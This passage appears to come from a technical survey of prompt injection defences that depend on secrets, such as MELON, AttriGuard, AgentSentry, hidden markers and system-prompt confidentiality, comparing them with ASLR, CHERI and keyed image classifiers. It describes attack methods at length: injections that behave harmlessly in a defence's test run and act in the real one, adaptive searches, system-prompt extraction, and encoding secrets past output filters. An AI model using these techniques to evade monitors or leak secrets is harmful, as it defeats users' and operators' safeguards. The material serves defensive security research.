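| MetaSecAlign 70B | 0% | 96% | 84% | 37 | 77 |

MELON nearly doubled the number of queries an attacker needed on GPT-5 Mini and slightly more than doubled it on MetaSecAlign, but a program can easily send 110 queries. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later reported a similar result on Gemini-2.5 Flash. Fixed attacks never got past MELON in the paper's 61 test cases, but an adaptive search succeeded in 82% of them within 200 queries and 90% within 500.

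Human contestants produced 69 successful attacks on MELON, although nobody had told them about it. The share of submissions that succeeded was still lower with MELON than without a defence on five of six model configurations. On Gemini-2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, it was 0.4% with MELON and 11.1% without. The exception was GPT-5 with low reasoning effort, at 2.4% with MELON and 1.9% without.

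The attacker didn't need to know about the masked run to reach 76%, because the search kept the candidates that got through, and these were the ones that happened to trigger the action only in the real run. This search requires feedback from the protected system. Someone who sends a single email and never learns the result can't search this way, so MELON's secrecy protects more against him than the 76% suggests.

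### A test that differs from real use

With full knowledge, the search soon found conditional injections, like the one that defeated the key-repeating detector. Such injections are possible because the two runs have to contain different requests. Otherwise, every legitimate call would match and raise an alarm. Both runs also contain the attacker's text, which the model interprets in light of the accompanying request. The attacker needs text that leads to his action under the user's request and to something else under the neutral one.

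The attacker has the same two options as against known-answer detection. One successful attack that Nasr and colleagues published makes an exception for the neutral task. Under its instructions, the agent should write a plain summary if the text is part of a file-summarisation task, and the attack even includes the file name from MELON's prompt. Another is tied to the user's likely request. The agent should send the attacker's email only if the task is to identify an event's participants, and otherwise send a harmless message to a different address.

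In the inbox example, an exception for summaries would disable the attack in the real run as well, because the user has also asked for a summary. The attacker would have to find some other difference between the two runs. MELON provides several, since its masked run presents the emails as the contents of a file and adds worked examples.

Malware analysts have a similar problem. They run suspicious programs in an isolated environment to see what the programs do, but some malware checks for signs of such an environment and behaves harmlessly if it finds any. Analysts can remove these signs by making the environment more like an ordinary computer. MELON can't remove every difference between the masked run and an ordinary one, because comparing the runs is informative only if the request has been changed.

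### Randomising the neutral task

The defender could choose the neutral task at random for each run, which would probably have little effect on security or utility. Zhu and colleagues tried a paraphrase of their prompt and three other tasks: judging sentiment, checking grammar and translating. The strongest of their fixed attacks succeeded between 0.95% and 1.43% of the time, and utility without attacks stayed between 67% and 70%. With one masked run at a time, the model calls would still cost about twice as much as without a defence.

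Randomising the neutral task should stop an attacker from making an exception for one known task. He could still make his instruction conditional on the user's likely request, because no neutral task on the list would meet that condition. He could also use any difference between the two runs that doesn't depend on which task is chosen, such as the file. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Nasr and colleagues attacked a randomised version, so it isn't clear how much harder it would be to break.

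Using n neutral tasks at once, each in its own masked run, takes n + 1 model calls per step, so the 100 runs in the example for the proof would need about 50 times as many calls as ordinary MELON. If one match is enough for an alarm, each extra run can only add false alarms. With five runs and an independent 9.28% chance each, 39% of harmless tasks would cause a false alarm. The true figure would probably be much lower, because the same few tasks, such as paying a bill, would tend to cause one in every run. Averaging the scores avoids this increase but lets through an injection that most of the neutral tasks fail to trigger.

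A neutral task that closely resembled the user's request would be harder for an attacker to exclude with a condition, but it would also produce the same legitimate actions as the request. If the user wants a summary sent to Dana and the neutral task is to send Dana a short note, both runs will propose an email to Dana. MELON compares only the recipients, so it will raise an alarm even when the inbox contains no injection.

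### Keeping the request and changing the text

AttriGuard (He et al., USENIX Security 2026) avoids this conflict by keeping the user's request in both runs and weakening the untrusted text in the second. A language model first rewrites structured data as ordinary sentences and commands as descriptions, so that "you should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. A stronger setting also tones down reasons, for example by changing "required" to "claimed to be relevant".

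The second run has the same history of actions as the first, so that small differences in planning don't build up. A tool call proposed by the first run goes ahead only if the second run proposes one like it. AttriGuard looks for a call to the same tool with the same details. If only the details differ, another model judges whether the call still fits the user's request. When AttriGuard blocks a call, the agent receives a warning and continues with the user's task.

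MELON raises an alarm when the runs agree, whereas AttriGuard blocks a call when they disagree. AttriGuard therefore blocks a conditional injection that works only in the real run. To succeed, the attacker has to write text that still leads to the intended action after AttriGuard's rewriting.

He and colleagues tested this with an adaptive search based on the one Nasr and colleagues used. The attacker knew the defence and could see which calls it blocked. Within 200 queries, the attacker succeeded in 4 of 61 cases on Gemini-2.5 Flash (6.56%) and 6 of 61 on Llama-3.3-70B (9.84%). Raising the limit to 500 queries made no difference on Gemini. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the Gemini result is about 2% to 16%.

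All the successful attacks aimed to get the agent to visit a certain website. The attacker could reduce his text to a remark that more information was available there, which left no command for the defence to weaken, and the agent treated the visit as a sensible part of the user's task. The tests left out attacks that need no tool call and tasks where the user lets outside text fully determine the action, which are two of MELON's weak points. On Gemini, the average task took 11 seconds without a defence, 17 with MELON and 32 with AttriGuard. AttriGuard is not provably robust, as He and colleagues plainly state.

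He et al. reported a 0% success rate for fixed attacks on AttriGuard, but a rival team, Zhang et al., measured averages of 1.5–7.3% on three other models. They also found that AttriGuard intervened in 21–26% of harmless tasks. Zhang et al. ran the same tests on a related defence, *CausalArmor* (2026), which removes one piece of the input at a time to measure its influence on the agent's action. Attacks on it succeeded about 12–13% of the time, and it intervened in 45–66% of harmless tasks.

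Zhang and colleagues' own defence, AgentSentry, combines a masked run with changes to the text. In the masked run, the model receives a fixed prompt, the probe, in place of the user's request. It must judge whether the returned text is meant to control the agent and, if so, quote the passage and name the action it would lead to. Software deletes the quoted passages and replays the agent with the user's real request. If both the planned action and the action named under the probe disappear, AgentSentry treats the agent as hijacked and continues the user's task from the cleaned text. It also compares several consecutive steps to catch injections that take effect late.

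None of the 949 fixed attacks succeeded on any of the three models, and AgentSentry intervened in only 2–5% of harmless tasks. For the adaptive test, Zhang and colleagues prepared 36 variations aimed at different parts of the defence. Of these variations, 19 worked on the unprotected agent, and two of those also got past AgentSentry. Both stated a false recipient as fact, so there was no instruction to delete. The defence blocked every working variation written with knowledge of the probe. In a separate set of longer tasks, where the injection could take effect many steps after the agent had read it, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded.

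AgentSentry still depends heavily on the probe. If the model overlooks the malicious passage, the software deletes nothing, and the replay produces the same action as before. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the probe with weaker versions, the attack success rate rose from zero to 20–21%, almost as high as the 22.5% they measured with deletion switched off. An attacker who knows the probe can therefore look for a passage that the model doesn't report under the probe but follows under the user's request. Testing 36 prepared variations is a much weaker check for such a passage than the search that broke MELON, which could revise its text hundreds of times for each scenario.

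## How the secret becomes known, and how long it lasts

The attacks on known-answer detection and FATH succeeded without the attacker learning any secret. Other attacks require the secret, and the defence stops them only until the secret leaks. The damage from a leak depends on how long the secret stays in use. A random marker may be in use for a few seconds, while the wording of a hidden test may stay the same for months.

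### Code, logs and insiders

A secret can leak without anyone questioning the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on customers' computers, so its prompts are in the software they download. Piebald AI recovered one of these prompts by decompiling the published package. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, compared that text with a version they had obtained by questioning the agent, and the two agreed closely in meaning. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, mention live products that kept their prompts in the JavaScript sent to the user's browser, where anyone can read them.

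Secrets can also leak through logs. Anyone who finds the inputs to one of Dorzhiev and Liu's hashed separators in a log can compute the separator. The secret key they recommend adding would prevent this, unless the log also contains the full prompt. A separator made for one request has expired by the time anyone reads the log, but longer-lived secrets remain useful to an attacker. In 2026 Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed 1.5 million access tokens from its records. Deep and colleagues note that these included OpenAI keys that agents had shared in plain text.

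Insiders can leak a secret by accident. In 2025 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that an employee of xAI, the company behind the Grok models, had put a key to its private models in a public code repository. GitGuardian, a firm that scans public code for leaked keys, warned the employee on 2 March, and the key still worked on 30 April. The key was not part of a prompt injection defence, but a hidden test question used in one would probably take even longer to replace.

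### Answers that never mention the secret

An attacker who can query a model repeatedly may be able to work out a secret that the model refuses to state. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight commercial models to protect a random number, then gave them harmless tasks, such as listing numbers of the same length. The models refused every direct request for the secret, but they tended to avoid it in their lists, which changed the pattern of numbers they produced. The researchers trained a small model to infer the secret from this pattern, using prompts that contained numbers they had chosen.

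The best attacks recovered every two-digit number from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, they recovered the whole number 82% of the time on Opus and 44% on Gemini. With eight digits, the best attack on any model recovered 41% of the individual digits, compared with 10% for guessing. The attacks recovered nothing from GPT-5.4 nano or Grok 4.1 Fast at four digits or more.

More forceful instructions to protect the number could make it easier to recover. On Opus, the attack got 5% of digits right when the instruction was a single line and 64% when it was a long policy. Fairoze and colleagues think this is because a model that avoids a value more strongly leaves a clearer gap where the value should be.

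A short code that stays the same for every user would be vulnerable to this attack. A 96-bit marker that changes with every request should be much safer, because the attacker has to know the secret's length, does worse on longer secrets, and can't combine answers from different requests. This is an inference from the researchers' results on numbers, since they didn't test long random strings.

### Models that repeat their prompts

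Usually the attacker doesn't need statistics, because the model repeats what is in its prompt. In 2023, users got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its instructions, including its codename, Sydney. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) describes an online game in which each player wrote a prompt that was supposed to grant access only to someone who entered a secret code. Players often put the code in the prompt, so attackers learned to extract the prompt first and then type in the code.

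Prompts still leak from most deployed applications. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, June 2026) reports leaks from 1,064 of the 1,200 applications tested, 200 from each of six commercial platforms. The leakage rate ranged from 81% to 93.5% across the platforms. The researchers couldn't see the real prompts, so they asked developers to confirm the leaks where possible. Otherwise, they required consistent output in at least seven of ten repetitions, and two people had to agree that the output was the prompt. About 1.6% of the leaked prompts contained credentials such as keys to outside services.

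About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions not to reveal the prompt. Such instructions often fail, but we can't tell from this figure how much they help, because Yang and colleagues give no matching figure for applications that didn't leak. Zheng and colleagues measured their effect more directly, on four models with prompts the researchers already knew. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the quality of what they extracted by 6.0%, and one that described the likely attacks reduced it by 18.4%.

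Their better-known result, recovering prompts from all 41 commercial models they tried, is weaker evidence because they counted an extraction as successful if different ways of asking gave similar answers. A model's answers about itself can be consistent and still wrong, and about 27% of these models gave the wrong developer.

A larger test, *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, avoided this problem by counting only exact copies of the 16-character string planted in the prompt. A human researcher and an AI agent together extracted the string from 296 of 363 models. A single standard request was enough for 116 of these. Another 17 models could not be tested, and the remaining 50 never leaked the string, including Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and all the GPT-6 models in the catalogue. In the last stage, the agent held about 2,700 conversations with the models that had not yet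 leaked the string, and only one more did.

The newest models from the leading companies are therefore much better at keeping a secret from a user who asks for it. The test didn't cover instructions hidden in emails or web pages. It also doesn't give a leak rate per request, because a single leak counted against a model regardless of the number of attempts.

Detectors and special training offer some protection, but they have drawbacks. Yang and colleagues found that DataSentinel, the detector with the hidden key, caught only 38.3% of requests for the prompt, because many of these requests don't hijack the model's task in the way the detector was trained to notice. The most effective defences replaced the written prompt with unreadable trained vectors. On three small open models, these nearly eliminated the leaks but made ordinary answers worse, with usefulness scores of roughly 4 to 5 out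 of ten, compared with 6 to 8 for defences that only added instructions. The researchers' own method keeps the written prompt and adds trained vectors after the protective instruction. It leaked about as little and scored over 33% higher on usefulness, but it requires access to the model's parameters.

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* tells developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It warns that attackers can work out many of a prompt's rules from the application's behaviour, without seeing the wording. In the new edition of the list, published in August, OWASP (2026) extends the entry to everything hidden from the user, including tool descriptions and retrieved documents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the new entry advises designers to assume that attackers can discover all of it.

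Anthropic has published the main system prompts for its Claude apps since 2024, and xAI began publishing Grok's in 2025. Public collections contain system prompts that outsiders have extracted from more than 30 other products. A defence that fails once the system prompt is known is a poor fit for such products.

### Nine defences against a persistent attacker

In an April 2026 evaluation, Deep and colleagues measured how long different defences could keep a secret from an attacker who learns from each attempt. They put three invented credentials in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second copy of Gemini attacked it in rounds of ten messages, keeping the five best and rewriting them for the next round. The researchers switched off Gemini's own safety filters and tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks.

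A simple program scored each reply, giving 0.3 for every credential that appeared, 0.1 for the assistant's name, and 0.05 for each run of seven or more words copied from the prompt. The researchers called a score of 0.9 or more critical, and the table shows when each defence reached that level.

| Defence | Critical leak |
|---|---|
| Screening of incoming messages | Round 39 |
| Instructions not to reveal secrets | Round 49 |
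| Delimiters around the user's text | Round 84 |
| Stated priority of system over user | Round 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | Round 277 |
| All of the above together | None in 500 rounds |
| Output filter alone | None in 500 rounds |
| All defences, including the output filter | None in 500 rounds |

The ninth configuration had no defence and revealed everything within ten rounds. Every individual defence that relied on the model to protect the credentials eventually failed, and so did the screening. The combination without an output filter also leaked, in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but its highest score was 0.1. A single credential would have scored 0.3, so the program never detected one in its output.

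The defences failed suddenly. After 25 rounds, the security rules placed before and after the user's text had let through only a fragment, for a score of 0.05, so a short test would have made them look safe. By round 277 the score was 0.95. In a separate test with no added defence and the models' normal safety settings, GPT-5.4 revealed all three credentials within ten rounds and Claude Sonnet 4.6 within 300.

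The output filter is ordinary code that checks each reply before the user sees it and blocks any reply that contains text from the system prompt. An attacker can talk the model into revealing a credential but has no way to talk the filter into letting it through. In repeated runs of the two configurations with this filter, Deep and colleagues found no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (They describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000, so the figure may be for each configuration.)

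That result is less complete than it sounds, because the filter and the scoring program both look only for exact copies. If the model had paraphrased a rule or encoded a credential, the filter would have let the reply through and the program would have scored it zero. The attacking model used the same score to choose which messages to improve, so nothing steered it towards such leaks. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss reworded and encoded text. Most of the team works for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing.

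An exact filter can miss a secret that a model encodes instead of writing out. Fairoze and colleagues planted a nine-digit US Social Security number in a personal assistant's files and trained an attack that made the assistant encode the digits in a harmless-looking feature of its text. The attack recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials on Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude nearly always wrote out the number as well, so a filter that checked that text could have caught it. Gemini never wrote it out, so the filter would have found nothing to match.

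In the inbox example, a filter could keep the random marker out of the assistant's replies, and out of outgoing emails if it checked those too. The inbox would still be exposed, because an incoming email could persuade the assistant to forward a message that doesn't contain the marker, and the filter would let that message through.

### How long a secret survives

Suppose an attacker makes m attempts to extract the same secret, and each has an independent probability q of succeeding. The probability that the secret survives them all is

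S = (1 − q)^m

In the test by Dorzhiev and Liu, one attack made Llama reveal a separator from the fixed list in 14 of 30 trials, so q was about 0.467. At that rate, a single separator used for every request would have a 15% chance of staying secret through three attempts. With only 30 trials, the 95% confidence interval for q runs from about 0.30 to 0.64, which puts that chance between 5% and 34%.

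Even at much lower leakage rates, the secret is likely to leak eventually. If q is 1%, there is a 50% chance that it has leaked after 69 attempts. If q is 0.01%, there is a 63% chance that it has leaked after 10,000 attempts, which a program could send in a day.

A private list of separators lasts longer than a single one because each leak reveals only one entry. Suppose the software picks one of 84 separators at random each time, and each attempt has probability q of leaking the one in use. After m attempts, the chance that the attacker already knows the next separator is 1 − (1 − q/84)^m. With q at 0.467, this is under 2% after three attempts but about 43% after 100.

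The formula assumes that q stays constant, but a persistent attacker improves. An estimate of q from the first 25 rounds of the April evaluation would have been far too low for the next 250. However, the attacker also has to receive what the model reveals. An attacker who emails someone else's assistant normally never sees the summary, so q is lower for him than for a user who can read every reply.

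Some secrets are fixed for the whole deployment, as hidden test wording and MELON's neutral task usually are. An attacker can then open his own account, question the assistant as often as he likes, and use what he learns to write an injection into an email to another customer. Anyone who learns the secret can also publish it.

If the secret changes with each session, an attacker can't learn another user's secret from his own session. But an agent may call its model dozens of times in one session, with the same secret marker each time. If a malicious web page gets the agent to include the marker in its next request to the attacker's website, the attacker can use the marker in the page that the site sends back.

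Making a new secret for every request to the model closes that gap too, provided the software also replaces the old markers in the conversation so far. A leaked marker is then out of date before the attacker can write anything with it. But an attack can still exploit the secret within a single request, because the model reads the secret and the attacker's email together. The attacker can refer to a hidden key without knowing it, as DataFlip does, or get the model to write under FATH's authorised tag. Changing the secret also has no effect on attacks that ignore it.

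### Randomised memory

Operating systems have used a similar secret for more than 20 years. Many programs have bugs that let an attacker overwrite part of the computer's memory. To take control, he often has to direct the program to a particular piece of code, so he needs its address. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) loads the code at a random address each time the program starts. Even if the attacker knows the program and the method, a wrong guess at the address will usually crash the program.

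Hovav Shacham and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, showed that the secret part of a memory address was too short to resist guessing on 32-bit computers. The address they needed had only 16 random bits, which allows 65,536 possibilities. Each wrong guess crashed one process of an Apache web server, and the server then started another with the same memory layout. Their attack took 216 seconds on average.

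Choosing a new layout after every guess would not have helped much. An attacker needs about 32,768 guesses on average to find a fixed layout among 65,536 possibilities, and 65,536 if the layout changes after each guess. Shacham and colleagues concluded that frequent changes add at most one bit of security against guessing, and they recommended moving to 64-bit computers, which have room for much longer random addresses.

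With guessing less practical, attackers looked for leaks. In *Hacking Blind*, Andrea Bittau and colleagues (2014) attacked 64-bit servers that restarted crashed processes without changing the memory layout. They guessed secret values one byte at a time, using crashes to tell whether each guess was right. An eight-byte value takes at most 2,048 guesses this way, instead of up to 2^64. Their attack took control of a server in under 4,000 requests. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* reports a possible parallel in one language model, whose refusals differed in a way that might let an attacker test fragments of the planted string.

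Kevin Snow and colleagues (2013), in *Just-In-Time Code Reuse*, defeated even memory layouts that changed every time a program ran. Starting from one leaked address, a script inside a web browser read the browser's code from memory and assembled an attack to fit the layout it found. Randomising the layout again at the next start would have been too late, because the script had already used the leak. A fresh marker has the same weakness when the attacker's text can use it within a single request.

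*Timely Rerandomization for Mitigating Memory Disclosures* (David Bigelow and colleagues, 2015) tried to shorten the secret's life further. After a program sends output, the system moves the program's code to new addresses before accepting more input, so an address leaked in the output is out of date when the attacker replies. This is similar to making a new marker for each request. Moving the code doesn't help if the attacker's script can read an address and use it without waiting for a reply.

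ASLR is still standard on Windows, Linux, macOS and the main phone systems. On 64-bit machines, an attacker often needs a second bug that leaks an address to get past it. On older 32-bit machines, the secret can be short enough to guess. In 2024 the security company Qualys demonstrated an attack on OpenSSH, the usual software for logging in to remote servers, that took six to eight hours on average on 32-bit Linux, partly because it had to guess an address. A random marker generally protects less than ASLR does, because many injections work without the marker.

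CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, protects memory without a secret. *The CHERI Capability Model* (Woodruff et al., 2014) describes an early version. On an ordinary processor, a pointer is a number that gives an address. CHERI adds the range of memory that the pointer may reach and what the program may do there. It also keeps a one-bit tag that ordinary instructions can't set. If an attacker overwrites a pointer with his own data, the hardware clears the tag and won't use the result as a pointer. The check works the same way each time, even if the attacker knows every address in the program.

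These checks stop a pointer from reaching outside its permitted range. CHERI needs additional software to stop a program from using memory after it has been released, and it doesn't stop a program from misusing memory it is allowed to reach. Microsoft's security researchers estimated in 2020 that CHERI, combined with other protections, would have reliably blocked at least two thirds of the memory-safety flaws reported to the company in 2019. Arm released a prototype CHERI processor called Morello in 2022, and companies have since begun to offer CHERI designs for embedded devices. CHERI has not reached mainstream phones or PCs, which would need new processors and recompiled software.

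## Why a defence that needs an ignorant attacker is fragile

Randomised memory addresses protect a program only while the attacker doesn't know them, whereas CHERI's checks work equally well if he does. Prompt injection defences also differ in whether they depend on the attacker's ignorance. There is a general argument for preferring controls that work whatever the attacker knows, but it doesn't show that a defence should never rely on a secret.

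### Knowledge and the success rate

Take one defence and keep the attacker's abilities fixed. In the inbox example, he can send an email and nothing else. Let K stand for everything he knows, and let S(K) be the highest attack success rate he could reach with any email that K enables him to write. If K′ contains everything in K and something more, then

S(K) ≤ S(K′)

because an attacker who knows more can ignore the extra knowledge and send the same email. S is therefore lowest for the ignorant attacker and highest for the all-knowing one, with the design-aware attacker somewhere between.

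A limit on the success rate of a well-informed attacker also applies to every attacker who knows less, so if an all-knowing attacker succeeds at most 1% of the time, every other attacker does too. When the 1% limit holds only for an ignorant attacker, attackers who know more could still succeed up to 100% of the time.

S is a maximum over all possible emails, so no experiment can measure it directly. Test attacks give only a lower limit, because a stronger attack may exist. Random testing is especially poor at finding a maximum. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who looks for it needs to find it only once.

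A defence proved or tested only against attackers with limited knowledge stays safe as long as their knowledge stays within that limit, which the defender can do little to control. Software can count the emails a sender submits, cap their length and withhold tools from the assistant, but it can't detect what the sender has read. Attackers also share what they learn. If each of 500 attackers has an independent 0.5% chance of working out how a hidden test works, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them will, and that attacker can publish the answer for the rest.

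The defender also gets no warning when an attacker learns how the defence works, because reading a paper about it leaves no trace in the defence's logs. The recorded success rate of attacks can stay near zero for a year and then jump in a day, even though nobody has changed the defence or the model.

A control whose limit on S holds for every K avoids all of these problems. If the assistant has no tool for sending email, the attacker can't make it forward a message, whatever he knows. Privacy research has moved towards guarantees of this kind. An older standard, k-anonymity, requires each person's identifying details in a published dataset to match those of at least k − 1 others. Choudhary and colleagues note that this standard failed against attackers who had outside information. Its successor, differential privacy, limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's record,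 and the limit holds whatever else the attacker knows.

One can measure a defence's fragility as the gap between S for the all-knowing attacker and S for the ignorant one. A small gap doesn't make a defence good, because a detector that every attacker can fool has no gap at all. Several detectors that keep nothing secret come close to this.

### Four ways past a secret

The attacks on secret-dependent defences got through in four ways:

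- The attacker learns the secret, by guessing it, by getting the model to repeat it or by finding it in a log. He can then forge a marker.
- He uses the secret without learning it. DataFlip tells the detection model to repeat whatever key it was given, and the attacks on FATH ask the model to put the attacker's answer under the authorised tag.
- He tells the test from real use. The conditional injections against MELON behave harmlessly in the masked run and take effect in the real one.
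- He succeeds without the secret. An email can give the model a good reason to forward a message and never mention the markers around it.

A single attack can combine these, as DataFlip does when it recognises the test and then uses the key. But only an attacker who forges something needs the secret's value, and an attacker will choose whichever way works best. If s with a subscript is the success rate of each way, then

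S(K) ≥ max(s_learn, s_use, s_distinguish, s_without)

Making the secret longer, changing it more often and filtering out leaks reduce only s_learn. Similarly, a longer list of separators could not bring PPA's breach rate below p.

To stop an attacker from using a secret he can't see, the defender has to keep the secret away from any model that reads the attacker's text. The defender can also make a test harder to recognise, but only up to a point, because known-answer detection and MELON both need the test to differ from real use.

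### How much the attacker needs to know

If three of the four ways to defeat a secret-dependent defence don't require knowing the secret, such defences should already fail against an attacker who knows only their design. The evidence is strong for some of these defences and incomplete for others.

The limited value of secrecy is clearest for DataSentinel, where hiding the key could have stopped only about 5% of attacks. MELON has no secret value, so an attacker who knows its design knows everything about the defence, and the search for an attack usually succeeded even without that knowledge.

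FATH resisted attacks better, though tailored attacks still worked between 5% and 54% of the time on two newer models. The tests don't show how much better an attacker would do if they knew the tags.

The evidence on random markers is less direct, because the adaptive search that defeated Spotlighting on most models was tested against fixed markers. On Llama, an attack text succeeded 38% of the time against fresh separators. It was written before the test by someone who made no use of the defence's design, so an attacker who did use the design could do at least as well. Knowing which separator is in use matters more for the list of 84 separators, since its designers assume that a correct guess always succeeds.

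Most of these defeats thus required less than unbounded knowledge. Some did require feedback, however, and knowledge and feedback can partly replace each other. The search broke MELON with feedback and no description of the defence, while DataFlip uses one template, written by hand from a description of the test. An attacker who knows the design can also build a copy and practise on it, which gives him feedback he would not get from the real system.

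### Why cryptographic keys are different

Cryptography seems to be a counterexample to the argument against relying on an attacker's ignorance. An attacker who knows an HMAC key can forge any message, so HMAC also fails against an all-knowing attacker. Yet banks and web services depend on HMAC, and it is not considered fragile, so the argument is too broad if it rules HMAC out.

But HMAC only requires that the attacker not know the key, so the limit on S holds for every K that doesn't include it. The defender still can't observe K, but the key is one short string, and he can control where it goes, give each customer a different one, and replace it if he suspects a leak.

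HMAC, too, is secure only against an attacker with limited computing power. Nasr and colleagues, who allow their attackers ample computation, accept that many real systems are secure only because breaking them would take more computation than current technology can deliver. They distinguish such systems from a defence that takes only a few days of GPU time to break. They argue that if a cluster of GPUs can break a defence in 24 hours, it doesn't have cryptographic security.

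A key can support a defence in this way if it meets five conditions, which follow from the four ways past a secret:

1. The secret is too large to guess.
2. The defender can replace it quickly, so that a leak does limited damage.
3. No model that reads the attacker's text can also read the secret. Otherwise the text can make the model reveal the secret or use it.
4. Ordinary software checks the secret and acts on the result. A model may accept a near miss, or the attacker may persuade it to skip the check.
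5. Without the secret, the attacker can't feasibly get what he wants, either directly or by behaving differently under test.

These conditions go further than the two that Carlini and colleagues set, because DataSentinel's key meets those two and still fails.

The fifth condition is the hardest to meet with a language model. A bank's software rejects a payment order that lacks a valid code, however persuasive the order is, so an attacker without the key gets nothing. But the inbox attacker wants the assistant to send an email, and the assistant can do that even if the attacker hasn't forged a marker.

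The table applies the conditions to the defences described so far. "Partly" under software checks means that software looks for a string or compares tool calls, but a model decides what to write.

| Defence | Secret | Too large to guess | Quick to replace | Kept from the model | Checked by software | Attack infeasible without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC on payment orders | Key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
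| PPA with a list | Separator in use | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Fresh random markers | Marker | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| FATH | Output tag | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| DataSentinel | Key to repeat | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| MELON | Second run and its wording | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Prompt Fencing | Signing key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Signed plan of tool calls | Signing key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for calls outside the plan |
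| Approval by phone | Phone's private key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the approver |

Fresh markers, FATH and DataSentinel use secrets that meet the usual standards for size and replacement. Their designers put most of the cryptographic effort into these two conditions, which matter least here because an attacker has easier options than guessing the secret.

Prompt Fencing keeps its key away from the model but meets only four conditions, because a correctly labelled email can still carry an injection. With the signed plan, the attacker would have to forge a signature to change a payment's recipient, so the key protects the payment as it would in a bank.

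Phone approval shows that the fifth condition can fail outside the model as well, if a tired or careless user approves the wrong action.

### Hidden gradients

Researchers in image recognition met this problem several years earlier. They were trying to stop adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. An attacker with access to the classifier usually finds these alterations by computing a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacker changes the pixels in the direction that increases the error, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

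A defence can block this search by making the gradient useless, for instance by adding a processing step that has no gradient. The harmful images still exist, but the usual method no longer finds them. Researchers call this gradient masking. It resembles a secret because it keeps useful information from the attacker, even if he can read all the code.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers argued that their defence held even against an attacker with full access to the classifier. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

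The attacks replaced the missing information with an approximation. If a defence cleaned up each image before classifying it, the cleaned image looked much like the original. The attacker could therefore run the cleaning step as usual but compute the gradient as if that step had changed nothing. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but accurate enough for the attack to work.

Randomised defences required a different attack, because the attacker knew how the defence drew its random values but not which ones it would draw for his image. He computed the gradient for many draws and followed the average to find an image that worked for most of them. Against a defence by Dhillon and colleagues that randomised the network itself, this reduced accuracy to 0%. Fresh randomness is a legitimate secret by Carlini and colleagues' standard, but it gave no protection here. The DataSentinel paper later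 used the same idea in its own adaptive test.

By contrast, a defence that hid nothing remained partly effective. Madry and colleagues had trained a classifier on new adversarial examples generated as training progressed. It still labelled 47% of attacked images correctly, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign that it relied on masked gradients.

Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms of gradient masking. One is that attackers who can only query a model do better than attackers with full access to it. S can't fall as K grows, so this result means the better-informed attackers used a poor method. The optimised attack on FATH, which did worse than plain English, may be another example.

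### Image classifiers with a secret key

Some researchers tried to make the information the attacker lacks a proper cryptographic secret. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) started from Kerckhoffs's principle and built a classifier that transforms each image using a key. They reported that it worked against the best-known attacks as long as the key stayed secret.

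*Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) describes a simple transformation of this type. It divides an image into blocks and shuffles the pixels in every block using the same secret order. A block of n pixels has n! possible orders, or about 21 trillion for n = 16. In the adaptive test, the attacker guessed a key at random, shuffled the image with it, computed the adversarial changes and then reversed the shuffle.

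*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) argued that an attacker gets no useful information about the model as long as the key stays secret. The provider transforms both the training images and new images with the key, so replacing a leaked key means retraining the classifier, which takes much longer than replacing a random marker.

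Two years later, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, defeated the block-wise defence without finding the key. Their attacker knew the network's parameters and the training images, as the defence's own assumptions allowed. The attack had three steps:

1. The attacker removes the secret transformation and puts a small trainable component in its place.
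2. He trains this component, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, until the combination labels the training images correctly.
3. He computes gradients through the combination and uses them to alter an image, which he then submits to the real classifier.

The classifier labelled 97% of ordinary images correctly but none of the attacked ones. The other attacks that Rusu and colleagues tried had left its accuracy at 69% under one of their two limits on how much an image could be changed, so a test that only guessed keys would have made the defence look strong. The number of possible keys didn't matter because the successful attack didn't need a key.

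Rusu and colleagues also built their own keyed defence, LINAC, which did better. It trains a tiny neural network to reproduce each image and gives the classifier some of that network's internal values instead of the pixels. A 64-bit key determines the tiny network's starting point and the order in which it learns the pixels. The classifier was 93% accurate with the right key. Across 100,000 random keys, its accuracy averaged about 30% and peaked at 57%.

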